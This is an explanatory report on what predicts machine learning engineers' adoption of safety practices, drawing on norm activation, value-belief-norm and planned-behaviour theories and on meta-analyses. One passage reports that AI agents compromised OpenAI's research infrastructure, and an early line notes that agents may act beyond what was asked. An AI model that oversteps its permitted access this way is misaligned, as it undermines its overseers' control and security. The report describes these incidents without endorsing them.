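# What predicts whether machine learning engineers adopt safety practices in their own work

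## What counts as a safety practice, and how widely are such practices used?

A safety practice is a concrete step that somebody takes, while building or releasing an AI system, to prevent the system from doing harm. Machine learning engineers build these systems, which get their behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. The systems screen job applicants, read medical scans, write text and computer code, and can now carry out long tasks on their own. A hiring model may harm people by marking down applicants from one ethnic group. A chatbot may explain how to make a poison, and an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages) may do things that nobody asked it to do.

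Companies usually classify such steps as "responsible AI", a term that covers work on fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and safety. A survey figure for responsible AI can so include many activities that don't involve work on a model, such as attending a training course.

One engineer may test every new version for dangerous behaviour, while another with the same worries about AI agrees that testing matters but ships without it. Psychologists who study voluntary behaviour that requires personal sacrifice, much of it environmental, would look for the cause in what each engineer values and feels obliged to do. Researchers who study organisations would look at their employers' deadlines, rewards and routines. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing which practices exist, who is free to adopt them, and how many people do.

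### From data to release

Work on a model begins with deciding what the system should do and finding data, such as text from the web, labelled photographs or records of past transactions. The engineer cleans the data and then trains the model by running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the data. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are trained first on a huge body of text and then, more briefly, on examples of good answers and people's judgements of which answer is better. The engineer then tests the model on material it has not seen, connects it to a product, releases it and monitors how it performs. Many engineers never train a large model and instead take one that another company has built, adjust it with a small data set of their own (fine-tuning), and build a product around it.

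The earliest step an engineer can take to prevent harm is to filter the training data. The engineer uses a word list or a small classifier to score every document for harmful content, such as instructions for making weapons, and drops those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more dangerous chemistry, but also more harmless chemistry. The model card for Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* lists "safety filtering" among its data preparation steps, along with removing duplicates and filtering for quality.

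Testing for harmful behaviour comes after training and before release. Testers give the model requests it should refuse and count how often it complies. In red teaming, people or other models search for inputs that get past the safeguards. Tests need to be repeated when a model is modified, because the changes can undo its safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper about models whose weights anyone can download, proposes a checklist for developers who modify such models. The checklist includes whether they repeated the safety tests after fine-tuning on people's preferences or after distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and whether they compared the results with the original model's.

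Documenting a model's limits usually means writing a model card, which accompanies the model and describes its purpose, data, test results and known weaknesses. A useful entry is specific, for example that the system mishears children or that nobody has tested it in Portuguese. Engineers can also report a concern at any stage, such as when they find that a test was skipped or that a model gives dangerous advice. They tell a manager or a safety team, or a regulator if that fails. A report can change the product only if somebody with authority responds.

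### Who decides, and at what cost

Engineers' values can affect whether they adopt a practice only where they have a choice, and they have little choice about many practices. Typical cases divide roughly as follows.

| Practice | Who usually decides | Cost to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what data went into a model | Engineer | Minutes |
| Noting a known weakness in the documentation | Engineer or team | An hour or two |
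| Running an existing safety test on a new version | Team, or nobody where the test is a default | Waiting time |
| Building new tests, red teaming | Team, with a budget from above | Days or weeks, and special skills |
| Filtering a whole subject out of the training data | Company | An argument over lost performance |
| Delaying a release | Company | Standing with colleagues, for whoever asks for it |
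| Raising a concern with a manager | Engineer | Little time, some risk to a career |
| Taking a concern outside the company | Engineer, within contract and law | Possibly the job |
| Keeping technical documentation for a regulator | Law | Paid working time |

A safety practice is a default if it happens unless an engineer acts to avoid it, as with a test that runs on every code change. Legal duties also take the decision away from the individual. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, so a company's compliance reveals little about whether the engineers who write it care about safety.

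The boundaries depend on the size of the firm, since in a start-up of four people the engineer is also the team and much of the company. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025), a study of people in product management who use generative AI, makes a coarser distinction. It separates steps that one person can take alone with few resources, such as asking about a model's data, from those that need staff, tools and approval from above, such as audits and red teaming.

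Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of a decision made well above the level of the individual engineer. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the company had released the model without a model card, apparently breaking promises to governments. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, a Google spokesperson said at the time that the company had tested the model internally, and the card appeared on 16 April. If the spokesperson was right, Google's staff had tested the model before the company published the card.

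A company can also impose a practice suddenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on work inside the firm, describes how OpenAI discovered in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions, and research teams had to rearrange their work to fit. They had to do this whatever they thought about the risk, so a survey of their values the month before would not have helped predict the change.

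### Belief, intention and act

Adopting a safety practice means carrying it out repeatedly in one's own work. A questionnaire about bias testing, which checks whether a model treats groups of people differently, might instead record a belief that every model should be tested, a plan to test the next one, or a single test run last month. Repetition matters because models change. If a team tests the first version of a model but none of the next five, it has five untested models in use. Psychologists call the difference between what people say they value or intend and what they do the attitude-behaviour gap.

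Even if many engineers regularly use safety practices, a good deal of harm could still occur. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which covers how companies, researchers and governments manage AI risk, cautions that the effectiveness of current measures is often uncertain and varies across time and uses.

Researchers can ask people what they do, look for traces in code and documents, or watch them work. Asking takes little effort, and it is the only easy way to learn about private acts such as raising a concern with a manager. But people forget, and they like to appear conscientious. They also interpret the same words differently. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 76.6% named a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like as a difficulty for themselves or their team, and a respondent in that position has to guess what counts as an "audit". People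 who answer a survey may also differ from those who do not. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of machine learning practitioners that received 22 replies, a response rate of 0.8%.

Written traces of engineers' work, such as model documentation, do not depend on anyone's memory, but they omit whatever a company keeps private. A paragraph copied from another model's documentation also looks much like one written after a week of testing. Direct observation comes closest to showing what engineers do, but it needs the employer's permission, covers few people, and may change their behavior while the observer is present.

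### What people in product management report

The most detailed recent figures on individual uptake come from Smith and colleagues, who released their study in January 2025 and presented a later version at a conference in June 2026. They surveyed 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays participants to answer questionnaires, and asked them to tick each responsible AI practice they had adopted. About 80% ticked at least one. The most common was protecting data privacy (46.9%), followed by taking a course on ethical or responsible AI (42.6%) and asking about the data or the model to understand its limits (38.3%). Fewer had documented data sets or models or taken similar steps towards transparency (30.7%), used methods for explaining a model's outputs (30.4%), tested for bias (30.0%) or audited the AI tools they used (25.4%). The least common was red teaming or other adversarial testing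 (14.2%, or 43 people).

The 80% figure is weak evidence because it includes respondents who had only once attended a course, which is more a preparation for a safety practice than an example of one. The percentages also don't measure how often respondents used any practice. The drop from privacy to red teaming is more informative, because the practices become less common roughly as they become more costly. According to the authors, a person can seldom carry out the practices near the bottom without an organisation's support. Course attendance is only a partial exception to the pattern, since the authors class it as costly because employers usually pay for it.

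This sample is also a poor basis for claims about engineers. Of the respondents, 49.2% described themselves as product managers, who set priorities for a product and coordinate the people who build it. Another 23.8% worked in product marketing, and only 7.6%, or some 23 people, called themselves product engineers. One in five respondents worked in information technology, fewer than in manufacturing and retail combined. People could qualify by using a chatbot or an AI assistant at work, without building anything. Self-reporting probably inflates the figures. The mix of occupations could bias them in either direction, because machine learning engineers have more occasion to test models than marketing managers do, and perhaps less reason to worry about customers' data.

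Of the four practices described above as part of an engineer's work, the survey's list covers testing and documentation but not filtering training data or reporting a concern.

Code gives more direct evidence of what engineers do. Foalem and colleagues searched 85 machine learning projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website, for calls to 20 software libraries for responsible AI. They found 5,733 calls, of which 89.3% concerned privacy and 2.1% fairness. The researchers had picked projects that already showed some attention to responsible AI, so the figures describe the mix of practices in such projects but don't measure how common that attention is. A single project that calls a privacy library in hundreds of places would also weigh heavily in the count. The same team read a sample of 382 issue discussions, where developers report bugs and propose changes, and judged that 31 (8.1%) dealt with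 at least one responsible AI principle. Privacy ranks first both in what product staff say they do and in what these programmers wrote into their code, so the ranking is less likely to be a product of either method.

### What published models and agents document

Documentation is the easiest practice for outsiders to count, but the counts vary widely. Most concern Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used two snapshots of the platform's model cards. In the first, which ran to 2022, 4,546 cards had a section on risks, and only 367 of those lacked risk information. In the second, which ran to 2024, the number of cards with such a section had grown fourteenfold to 64,116, but about 85% of them (54,448) said nothing of substance about risks. The number of cards that did therefore little more than doubled, from about 4,200 to 9,700. A likely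 cause of the empty sections is the model card template, which includes the heading by default and leaves the writing to the uploader. Copying was also common, and after removing duplicates the researchers had 2,672 cards with distinct risk content.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), a more recent and larger count, found a similar pattern. It checked about 98,000 Hugging Face models to see which fields of an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable inventory of a model's components and properties, could be filled from the available information. A licence was present for 73.1% of models, technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. The count for "intended use" was zero, although *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that intended use is a recurring category in model cards. The extraction software probably missed what developers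 wrote about intended use, and the same fault may have lowered the figure for safety risk assessments.

*AI Transparency Atlas* reports a much higher figure. Of 100 Hugging Face model cards of varied type and size, about 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, compared with more than 90% for the model's architecture and its performance measures. But the treatment of safety was often superficial. Much of the gap between 65% and 10% must arise because the higher figure counts any mention in a small sample, while the lower one counts completed fields across a mass of uploads, which presumably includes student exercises, private experiments and slightly altered copies. Passing mentions of safety seem common in cards for models that others are expected to use, but informative ones seem unusual.

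Commercial products do not do much better. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents and found no public information on 135 of the 240 safety-related items it checked (56%), with eight items per agent. Four of the 30 agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. Agent-specific evaluations matter because a model that safely answers questions may behave differently once it can spend money or delete files.

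Researchers writing about their own work seldom mention harm either. *What Limits Us?* (2026) classified the limitations that researchers in natural language processing (computing that deals with human language) described in their papers. Risks of bias or unfairness appeared in 453 papers (2.8%), and potential for misuse in 246 (1.5%). Some of the papers that didn't mention misuse surely had no plausible misuse to report, as with a better method for splitting sentences into words.

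Information can also be missing from a document because of an organisation's policy. In the 2025 edition of a transparency index, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives the company zero on whether it names the main public data sets behind its model, with the explanation that detailed reporting can create security vulnerabilities. The engineers who assembled the data still knew what was in it. Counts of documentation measure what organisations and uploaders choose to publish, and they are a poor guide to what any one engineer did beforehand.

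### When AI writes the code

All these measures assume that a person does the work, but at the leading AI companies that has changed within a year. OpenAI's September report uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers used coding agents, which write and run software on instruction, mainly for research and infrastructure code. By August, they were using agents more in every phase, notably for technical help and monitoring training runs, though high-level planning remained a minimal share of that use.

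OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how much delegated work agents finish alone. They completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise. The same article reports that over two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents working in parallel at the busiest moment of a typical day. Agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

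According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), humans remain involved where parts of its AI research are becoming automated, and the research has not sped up significantly from end to end. At OpenAI, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention during the six months before the September report.

AI agents shift the engineer's effort from writing to requesting and checking. An agent can draft a filter, a set of harmful test prompts or a model card in minutes, which reduces the work involved in several practices in the table above. Someone still has to request them and read the result closely enough to notice if, for example, the filter misses half of what it should catch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a case in which Claude, the company's model,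 diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer's safety practice in this case was whatever checking they did before approving the deployment.

A safety test in a code repository used to be fair evidence that an engineer had thought to write one, but now an agent may have added it unprompted, or an engineer may have written one standing instruction that makes every agent on the team run the test. Records of engineers' sessions with agents would be better evidence, since they can show what the engineer requested and whether anyone intervened before the work went ahead. Companies hold those records, and OpenAI has already used an automatic classifier on its own records to judge whether tasks succeeded and how often people intervened. Counting how often researchers ask for a safety test, or send one back as inadequate, would need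 much the same method.

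## How do norm activation and value-belief-norm theory explain costly voluntary action?

Since the 1960s, social psychologists have studied how people decide whether to give blood, volunteer their time or save energy at home. In each case the person gives something up, and most of the benefit goes to others. Shalom Schwartz's norm activation model explains these acts by a feeling of moral obligation. Value-belief-norm theory, from Paul Stern and his co-workers, traces that feeling to a person's general values. The main rival, the theory of planned behaviour, explains the same acts without treating morality as a separate factor.

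### How an obligation forms

Schwartz (1977), in *Normative influences on altruism*, argued that people help others partly because of personal norms, which are felt moral obligations to act in a certain way. People enforce these norms on themselves, feeling pride when they follow them and guilt when they break them. Shipley and van Riper (2022), in *Pride and guilt predict pro-environmental behavior*, pooled three decades of research and found that people who expect to feel these emotions intend or report more environmental behaviour. Other people enforce social norms, by approving or disapproving. An engineer who would feel guilty about shipping an untested model even if nobody found out has a personal norm, while one who tests only because colleagues would object is following a social norm.

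People can hold a personal norm that has no effect on them at a given moment. Ai and Rosenthal (2024), in *The model of norm-regulated responsibility for proenvironmental behavior*, list four steps from Schwartz's theory that activate the norm. For example, a woman who hears that a hospital is short of blood has to notice the need, see that donating would help, judge herself healthy enough to donate, and feel that it is up to her to do so. She feels obliged to donate only after all four steps. Before acting, she also weighs the time and discomfort, how she would think of herself afterwards, and how other people would react.

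Some researchers have used "responsibility" to mean responsibility for having caused a problem, and others to mean the belief that one can do something useful about it. An engineer who builds a product on another company's model may feel that she did not create the model's faults but could still catch them. Her responsibility score would then depend on the questionnaire's wording.

Harland, Staats and Wilke (2007) noted that environmental tests of the theory usually measure awareness of the need and responsibility, but not whether people think an action would work or feel able to carry it out. Adding these two steps improved the theory's explanations in a survey of 345 people and an experiment with 166 students. *Explaining prosocial intentions* (2010) likewise treats perceived control over a problem as a separate variable. Both steps matter for engineers, whose authority to delay or change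 a release varies widely.

In *Normative explanations of helping behavior* (1973), Schwartz tested the model on a potentially demanding request. He sent women a questionnaire about their personal norms on donating bone marrow to a stranger and about how readily they accepted responsibility. Three months later, 132 women received an appeal from an unrelated source to join a pool of potential donors. The strength of the personal norm made a substantial difference to whether women volunteered if they accepted responsibility, but no difference if they tended to deny it. Joining the pool is a smaller commitment than donating marrow, but a larger one than answering a questionnaire.

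### Defence against an obligation

When the costs and benefits of helping look about equal and the outcome matters, people find the decision uncomfortable, put it off and reassess the situation. Blamey (1996), in *The Activation of Environmental Norms*, describes four kinds of denial that can then relieve the discomfort, following a version of the model that Schwartz refined with Judith Howard. A passer-by may deny the need by deciding that a man lying on the pavement is just drunk, deny that any action would work by assuming that the police would arrive too late, or deny his own ability to help. He may also accept that the man needs help and that he could give it, but decide that somebody else is responsible.

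After each denial, the person weighs the costs and benefits again, and the cycle continues until one outweighs the other or time runs out. Vague information makes denial easier. In Blamey's example, someone who does not know whether 200 or 200,000 birds need help can assume it is 200 and keep his money without feeling guilty.

In *Explanations of the moderating effect of responsibility denial* (1980), Schwartz and Howard compared three interpretations of why personal norms predict behaviour poorly among people who tend to deny responsibility. They gave 141 students the chance to volunteer time to read to blind children. Those who tended to deny responsibility offered little time, however strong their personal norms were. The results supported the interpretation that people use denial as a defence against self-reproach for doing nothing.

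Surveys of engineers' beliefs are hard to interpret because engineers may play down a risk to justify having ignored it. An engineer who has shipped untested models may since have persuaded herself that the risk was small. A researcher who surveys her now will find that she tests little and has little concern about the risk, and may conclude that the low concern came first.

Denying responsibility is also easier when other people seem to be dealing with the problem. Ai and Rosenthal analysed a survey of 1,400 Singapore residents about avoiding litter. Respondents who thought that most others already took care felt less responsible themselves and, in turn, reported taking less care. The effect was weaker among those who thought that others expected them to take care. A belief that the safety team tests everything might affect engineers in the same way.

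Moral pressure can also provoke resistance. In *Elicitation of moral obligation and self-sacrificing behavior* (1970), an earlier study of appeals for bone marrow donors, Schwartz proposed that people refuse when the pressure seems illegitimate.

### Sequence or conditions?

Psychologists disagree about how awareness and responsibility relate to the personal norm. Some think that awareness of harm makes people feel responsible, and that this feeling produces the norm, a sense of obligation that leads them to act. Others think the norm already exists, and that awareness and responsibility determine how strongly it affects behaviour. The bone marrow study fits the second view, since some women held strong norms that had no effect on their behaviour.

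If the sequence is right, an employer's campaign has to start by making engineers aware of the harm. But if the norm already exists, persuading them that testing is their job may be enough.

De Groot and Steg (2009), in *Morality and Prosocial Behavior*, compared the two readings in five questionnaire studies on energy policies, the price of driving, air pollution, a proposed methadone clinic and blood donation. The samples ranged from about 100 to 490 people. If the factors form a sequence, responsibility works through the personal norm, so it should predict people's intentions less well once the analysis accounts for the norm. This happened in all five studies, although in three responsibility kept some influence of its own.

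The evidence for the second reading was inconsistent. Awareness or responsibility changed the norm's effect in three of the studies, but this added only one to three percentage points to the explained variation (the share of the differences between people that the predictors account for). In two of the three, the norm had a stronger effect on people who were less aware of the problem, the opposite of what this reading predicts.

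De Groot and Steg concluded that the sequence is the better interpretation. Their studies test this only to a limited extent, because people answered all the questions in one sitting and most of the outcomes were opinions or intentions. Someone who has decided to give blood may then feel more responsible for giving it, which would produce the same correlations. De Groot and Steg also acknowledge that such surveys are poor at detecting the effects the second reading predicts.

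Their blood donation study included one outcome close to an act, whether students asked to register as donors or to receive more information. The personal norm did have more effect on this outcome among students who felt more responsible, as Schwartz would expect, though the result was only borderline significant. Among the same students, the norm explained 40% of the variation in intentions to give blood but only 19% of the variation in these requests.

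Both readings may be right, but about different norms. Blamey suggests that a person can hold a general norm, such as doing one's bit for the environment, long before any occasion to act on it. Awareness and responsibility then turn it into a specific norm, such as recycling paper. An engineer might believe for years that people should not release dangerous products, but feel obliged to run a particular test only after learning what it can catch.

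### From general values to particular acts

Norm activation begins when somebody notices a need, and it does not explain why some people notice or mind more than others. Stern, Dietz and colleagues (1999), in *A Value-Belief-Norm Theory of Support for Social Movements*, looked for the answer in people's values. They wanted to explain why members of the public support the environmental movement without becoming activists. Schwartz had been concerned with harm to other people, and they widened this to threats against anything that a person values, including other species. The full chain runs as follows:

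values → ecological worldview → awareness of consequences → ascription of responsibility → personal norm → behaviour

The relevant values are altruistic (concern for other people), biospheric (concern for other species and the natural world) and egoistic (concern for one's own wealth and standing). Altruistic and biospheric values should strengthen the later links, and egoistic values usually weaken them. The ecological worldview is a general belief that human activity seriously damages a fragile natural world. Someone with this worldview will more readily believe a specific claim, such as that a factory's waste is killing fish. This belief is called awareness of consequences. If the person also thinks they can do something about the waste, they feel obliged to act. Stern and colleagues regard this last step as a simple rule that people apply quickly, without weighing all the pros and cons.

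A 1994 telephone survey of 420 Americans tested value-belief-norm theory. The personal norm was the only psychological measure in the survey that predicted all three kinds of non-activist support: buying habits, ordinary political acts and willingness to make financial sacrifices. Values, worldview and awareness together explained 56% of the variation in the norm.

The survey did not measure responsibility, one link of the chain. Six of the nine questions about personal norms concerned the duties of government and business, so the label "personal" fits poorly, although a scale of the other three gave similar results for most outcomes. The researchers also could not separate biospheric from altruistic values, because people who scored high on one also scored high on the other. Steg, Dreijerink and Abrahamse (2005), in *Factors influencing the acceptability of energy policies*, later tested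 the whole chain among 112 Dutch respondents and found support for its order. They measured approval of policies, and De Groot and Steg used the same survey as the first of their five studies, so it does not count as separate evidence.

### Where values matter less

In *Toward a Coherent Theory of Environmentally Significant Behavior*, Stern (2000) argued that environmental acts fall into several types with different causes. The table below pairs his types with rough equivalents in AI and gives the share of variation the theory explained in the 1994 survey.

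| Type of behaviour | Environmental example | Rough equivalent in AI | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activism | Joining a demonstration | Protesting outside an AI company | 4% |
| Citizenship | Writing to an official | Signing a petition for an AI law | 30% |
| Support for policy | Accepting higher taxes | Accepting a law that slows releases | 35% |
| Private acts | Buying organic food | Choosing a chatbot for its safety record | 19% |
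| Acts inside organisations | Designing a cleaner product | Testing a model before release | Not measured |

An engineer's safety practices belong in the last row. Stern mentioned engineers as people who can design products in more or less harmful ways. He thought such acts could have a great effect, because organisations are the largest direct source of many environmental problems. He also expected these acts to have different causes from political and household behaviour. The theory's best results therefore come from behaviour that has little in common with an engineer's work.

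Stern also thought that circumstances often outweigh attitudes. In his account, attitudes matter most when circumstances neither help nor hinder an act, and hardly at all when they compel it or rule it out. He cited a study of household energy use in which attitudes, beliefs and norms accounted for 59% of the explainable variation in thermostat settings, 44% in cheap improvements such as sealing draughts, and 25% in large investments such as insulation. Stern hypothesized from this that the more an act matters for the environment, the less it depends on attitudes. In AI, this would mean that an engineer's values better predict whether she records a model's known weakness in its model card than whether she asks for a release to be delayed.

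Incentives alone did not determine whether people acted either. When American electricity companies offered to pay 93% of the cost of home insulation, between 1% and almost 20% of households accepted each year, apparently depending on how the companies publicised the offer. Stern concluded that people often face several obstacles at once, and that their behaviour changes little until a programme removes the right combination. He counted skills and habit as separate causes of behaviour, and noted that in organisations, habit takes the form of standard procedure.

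People with good intentions may also act in ways that don't help. Stern notes that many Americans still avoided spray cans to protect the ozone layer two decades after a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals in them. An engineer can make a similar mistake by faithfully running a test so easy that every model passes.

### The theory of planned behaviour

Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour starts with a particular act and holds that the best predictor of whether people do it is their intention to do it. Three things shape that intention: their attitude, meaning whether the act seems good or bad on the whole; the social norm, meaning the pressure they perceive from others; and perceived control, meaning their belief that they have the necessary skills and resources.

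An early version of the theory did include personal norms. According to Harland's (2001) thesis on environmental behaviour, Ajzen and his colleague Martin Fishbein removed them in 1970 because they correlated so closely with intentions that they seemed to measure the same thing. But on Schwartz's account of defence, people can feel obliged to act and then talk themselves out of it before they form any intention, so the obligation and the intention must be different. Fishbein and Ajzen later accepted that Schwartz had found a way to tell the two apart.

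Ajzen's theory has a good record where people act for their own benefit. In one study that Harland describes, it explained between 36% and 82% of the variation in students' intentions to examine themselves for cancer or look after their teeth. Moral obligation matters less for these behaviors than for donating bone marrow to a stranger. In Schwartz's bone marrow study, women's earlier intentions to donate did not help predict who volunteered once he had accounted for norms and responsibility. Many researchers now combine the theories by adding the personal norm to Ajzen's three influences on intention.

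### A skipped test, two days before release

An engineer might discover on Tuesday that nobody has run the harmful-behaviour test on the final version of her company's chatbot, which answers questions about medicines and is due for release on Thursday. The test takes a day, and a bad result would delay the launch.

In the norm activation model, she feels no obligation to act if she takes the missing result for a clerical slip. Even if she sees a danger to patients, she may feel no obligation because she can't think of anything useful to do in two days, has no access to the machines that run the test, or considers testing to be the safety team's job. Otherwise, she feels obliged to act and weighs that feeling against a day's work and her colleagues' annoyance.

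If the two sides seem equal, she may defend herself against the obligation by deciding, for example, that the last round of training changed only the chatbot's tone, or that management would launch it whatever the test showed. Deliberating also takes time, and the chatbot will launch on Thursday unless somebody intervenes.

In value-belief-norm theory, an engineer's long-standing values and beliefs can also explain why she doesn't feel obliged to run a missing test. She may care more about promotion than about strangers' health. Or she may care about strangers but believe that carefully trained models rarely do harm, a general outlook that corresponds to the ecological worldview in Stern's causal chain. Either would make her less likely to see the missing test as a threat. Context can also make her personal norm irrelevant. If the release system blocks every untested model, the test will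 happen whatever she feels, and if only a manager can order the test, she can only ask for it.

In the theory of planned behaviour, she may want to run the test without feeling any obligation, simply because a public failure would hurt the company more than a delay. Her intention will be weaker if she thinks late testing is a waste of effort, expects her team to resent it, or doubts that she can finish by Thursday. But one strong influence can make up for a weak one, so she may go ahead despite her team's disapproval. Even if her intention is firm, she can't run the test while another team is using the machines. In norm activation, by contrast, the obligation doesn't form if a single step is missing.

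All of these paths result in the same untested release, so a researcher cannot tell from the outcome alone which theory is right. The researcher would have to ask the engineer before Thursday what she had noticed, whose job she thought it was, and what she believed she could do.

### Why values predict weakly

The length of Stern's chain is itself a reason to expect a weak connection between values and behaviour. Suppose that each of the six variables has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These numbers are invented, but 0.5 would be a strong result in most surveys. If each variable acts only through the next, the correlation between values and behaviour is the product of the five links:

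0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained. The personal norm, one link away from behaviour, would explain 25% of the differences between engineers. Responsibility would explain about 6%, awareness of consequences under 2%, and values about 0.1%. A researcher would need roughly 8,000 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.03, so a survey of 300 engineers would probably find no relationship between values and testing, even if every link in the chain were real.

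Assuming that each variable acts only through the next is stricter than Stern's theory, in which a variable can also directly affect others further along the chain. De Groot and Steg's results suggest that such direct effects are common. In their study of driving, awareness correlated at 0.47 with responsibility, and responsibility correlated at 0.47 with the personal norm. If awareness affected the norm only through responsibility, the correlation between the two would be 0.22, but it was 0.63. The other four studies show the same pattern with smaller gaps, though part of each gap may arise because people answer similar questions on one form in similar ways.

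Shortcuts make values better predictors of behaviour, but not necessarily by much. If values also had a direct effect of 0.2 on behaviour in the invented example, their correlation with it would rise from 0.03 to 0.23. They would then explain about 5% of the variation in behaviour, compared with about a quarter for the personal norm.

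## How well do these theories predict what people do?

Psychologists have tested these theories in many surveys, mostly about how people travel, recycle and use energy at home. Results vary between surveys, so the best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. The meta-analyses below show whether a felt obligation predicts behaviour, and how strongly it does so compared with intention, habit and perceived control, but none of them covers people who build AI systems.

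### What the pooled surveys found

*Twenty years after Hines, Hungerford, and Tomera* (Bamberg and Möser, 2007) combined 57 samples from 46 studies, and *A Comprehensive Model of the Psychology of Environmental Behaviour* (Klöckner, 2013) combined 56 data sets. The table gives the average correlation of each measure with behaviour.

| Measure | 2007 analysis | 2013 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | 0.52 | 0.55 |
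| Habit | – | 0.46 |
| Attitude to the act | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Personal norm | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Perceived control | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Social norm | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Feelings of guilt | 0.30 | – |
| Awareness of consequences | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Ascription of responsibility | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Ecological worldview | – | 0.09 |
| Altruistic and biospheric values | – | 0.06 |

Measures about the specific behavior predict it best, and general values barely predict it. The two columns are not independent, because nine studies appear in both. The responsibility figures also come from somewhat different questions, because the 2007 analysis counted seeing oneself as a cause of the problem as responsibility.

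Both analyses then tested which variables affect behaviour directly and which work through others. In Bamberg and Möser's model, attitude, perceived control and the personal norm contribute about equally to intention and together explain 52% of its variation. Intention explains 27% of the variation in behaviour, and once the model included it, none of the other variables improved the prediction. A personal norm therefore affects behaviour only by strengthening intention, and it affects behaviour less than it affects intention. People whose norm is one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) stronger than average do about 0.15 standard deviations more of the behaviour.

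Klöckner found that intention, habit and, more weakly, perceived control directly predicted behaviour, and together explained 36% of its variation. He suggests that the earlier analysis missed the direct effect of control because its samples were smaller. Habit probably looks like a stronger predictor than it is, because researchers measured it only for things people do often, such as driving to work. But an engineer who runs a test before every release may also come to do so out of habit, without thinking about patients or users.

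Values helped to predict personal norms in this model, alongside awareness, responsibility, worldview, social norms and perceived control, but values barely predicted behaviour. The correlation between the two was 0.06, with a margin of error that includes zero. This is close to the 0.03 that a strict chain with links of 0.5 would produce. The strict chain fitted the data badly, scoring 0.83 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want about 0.95. A model in which each belief and value could affect the personal norm directly scored 0.965.

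The results behind these averages vary widely. Bamberg and Möser give a plausible range of 0.12 to 0.61 for the correlation between the personal norm and behaviour. They also found that only two of their 15 correlations between intention and behaviour were below 0.20, fewer than chance variation between small studies should produce. Researchers may have left weak results unpublished, in which case the 27% figure is too high.

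Newer research has found a lower figure. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, summarised 465 tests that measured people's intentions first and their behaviour later. The average correlation was 0.42, which corresponds to 18% of the variation in behaviour. Much of that reflects people carrying on as before, since someone who exercised last month will probably both intend to exercise and do it. In the studies that took past behaviour into account, the correlation fell to 0.22. That is the relevant figure for an employer who wants engineers to start testing, because starting would be a change from their past behaviour.

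Evidence supports perceived control as a predictor of behaviour. *Efficacy Beliefs and Natural Resource Conservation* (Scaglioni, Albertoni and colleagues, 2026) pooled 50 studies on saving water and energy and protecting soil, forests and wildlife. People's confidence that they could carry out an act correlated at 0.47 with their intention and 0.41 with their behaviour. Their belief that the act would do any good correlated at 0.34 with behaviour. Both beliefs are steps in norm activation, and Harland and colleagues complained that environmental tests usually leave them out. But results varied so much across studies that in a new population the correlation between confidence and behaviour could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to about 0.7.

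### Telling adopters from non-adopters

Explaining 27% of the variation means that if a researcher guesses how much each person does from the strength of that person's intention, the squared errors are 27% smaller than if the researcher guesses the average for everyone. The typical error is only about 15% smaller.

Suppose a company ranks its engineers by how strongly they intend to test their models, and later ranks them by how much they test. With a correlation of 0.52 and scores that follow a bell curve, about 67 of every 100 engineers in the top half for intention would also be in the top half for testing. With random selection, about 50 would be. Ranking by personal norm instead, using the 2007 correlation of 0.39, would give about 63, and ranking by values would give about 52. A manager could learn something about the group from a questionnaire about intentions but would misjudge about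 a third of the individuals, and a questionnaire about values would be almost useless for predicting who tests more.

Rare practices are even harder to predict. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 14% of respondents reported red teaming or similar tests. If intention correlated at 0.52 with people's tendency to do this testing, about 23% of people in the top half for intention would do it, compared with 5% in the bottom half. Most of the people who did it would have strong intentions, but more than three quarters of those with strong intentions would not do it. A researcher could therefore easily overestimate the importance of motivation by interviewing only red teamers, or underestimate it by interviewing only motivated engineers.

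### Reported and observed behaviour

Most of these studies asked people what they did. Kormos and Gifford (2014) looked for studies that measured the same pro-environmental behaviour both by questionnaire and by a more objective method, such as a meter reading, a trained observer or the account of a spouse or housemate. According to NAAEE's *The Validity of Self-Report Measures of Pro-Environmental Behavior*, a summary for environmental educators, they found 15 such studies covering 6,260 people or households. Self-reports and objective measures correlated at 0.46, so they shared 21% of their variation.

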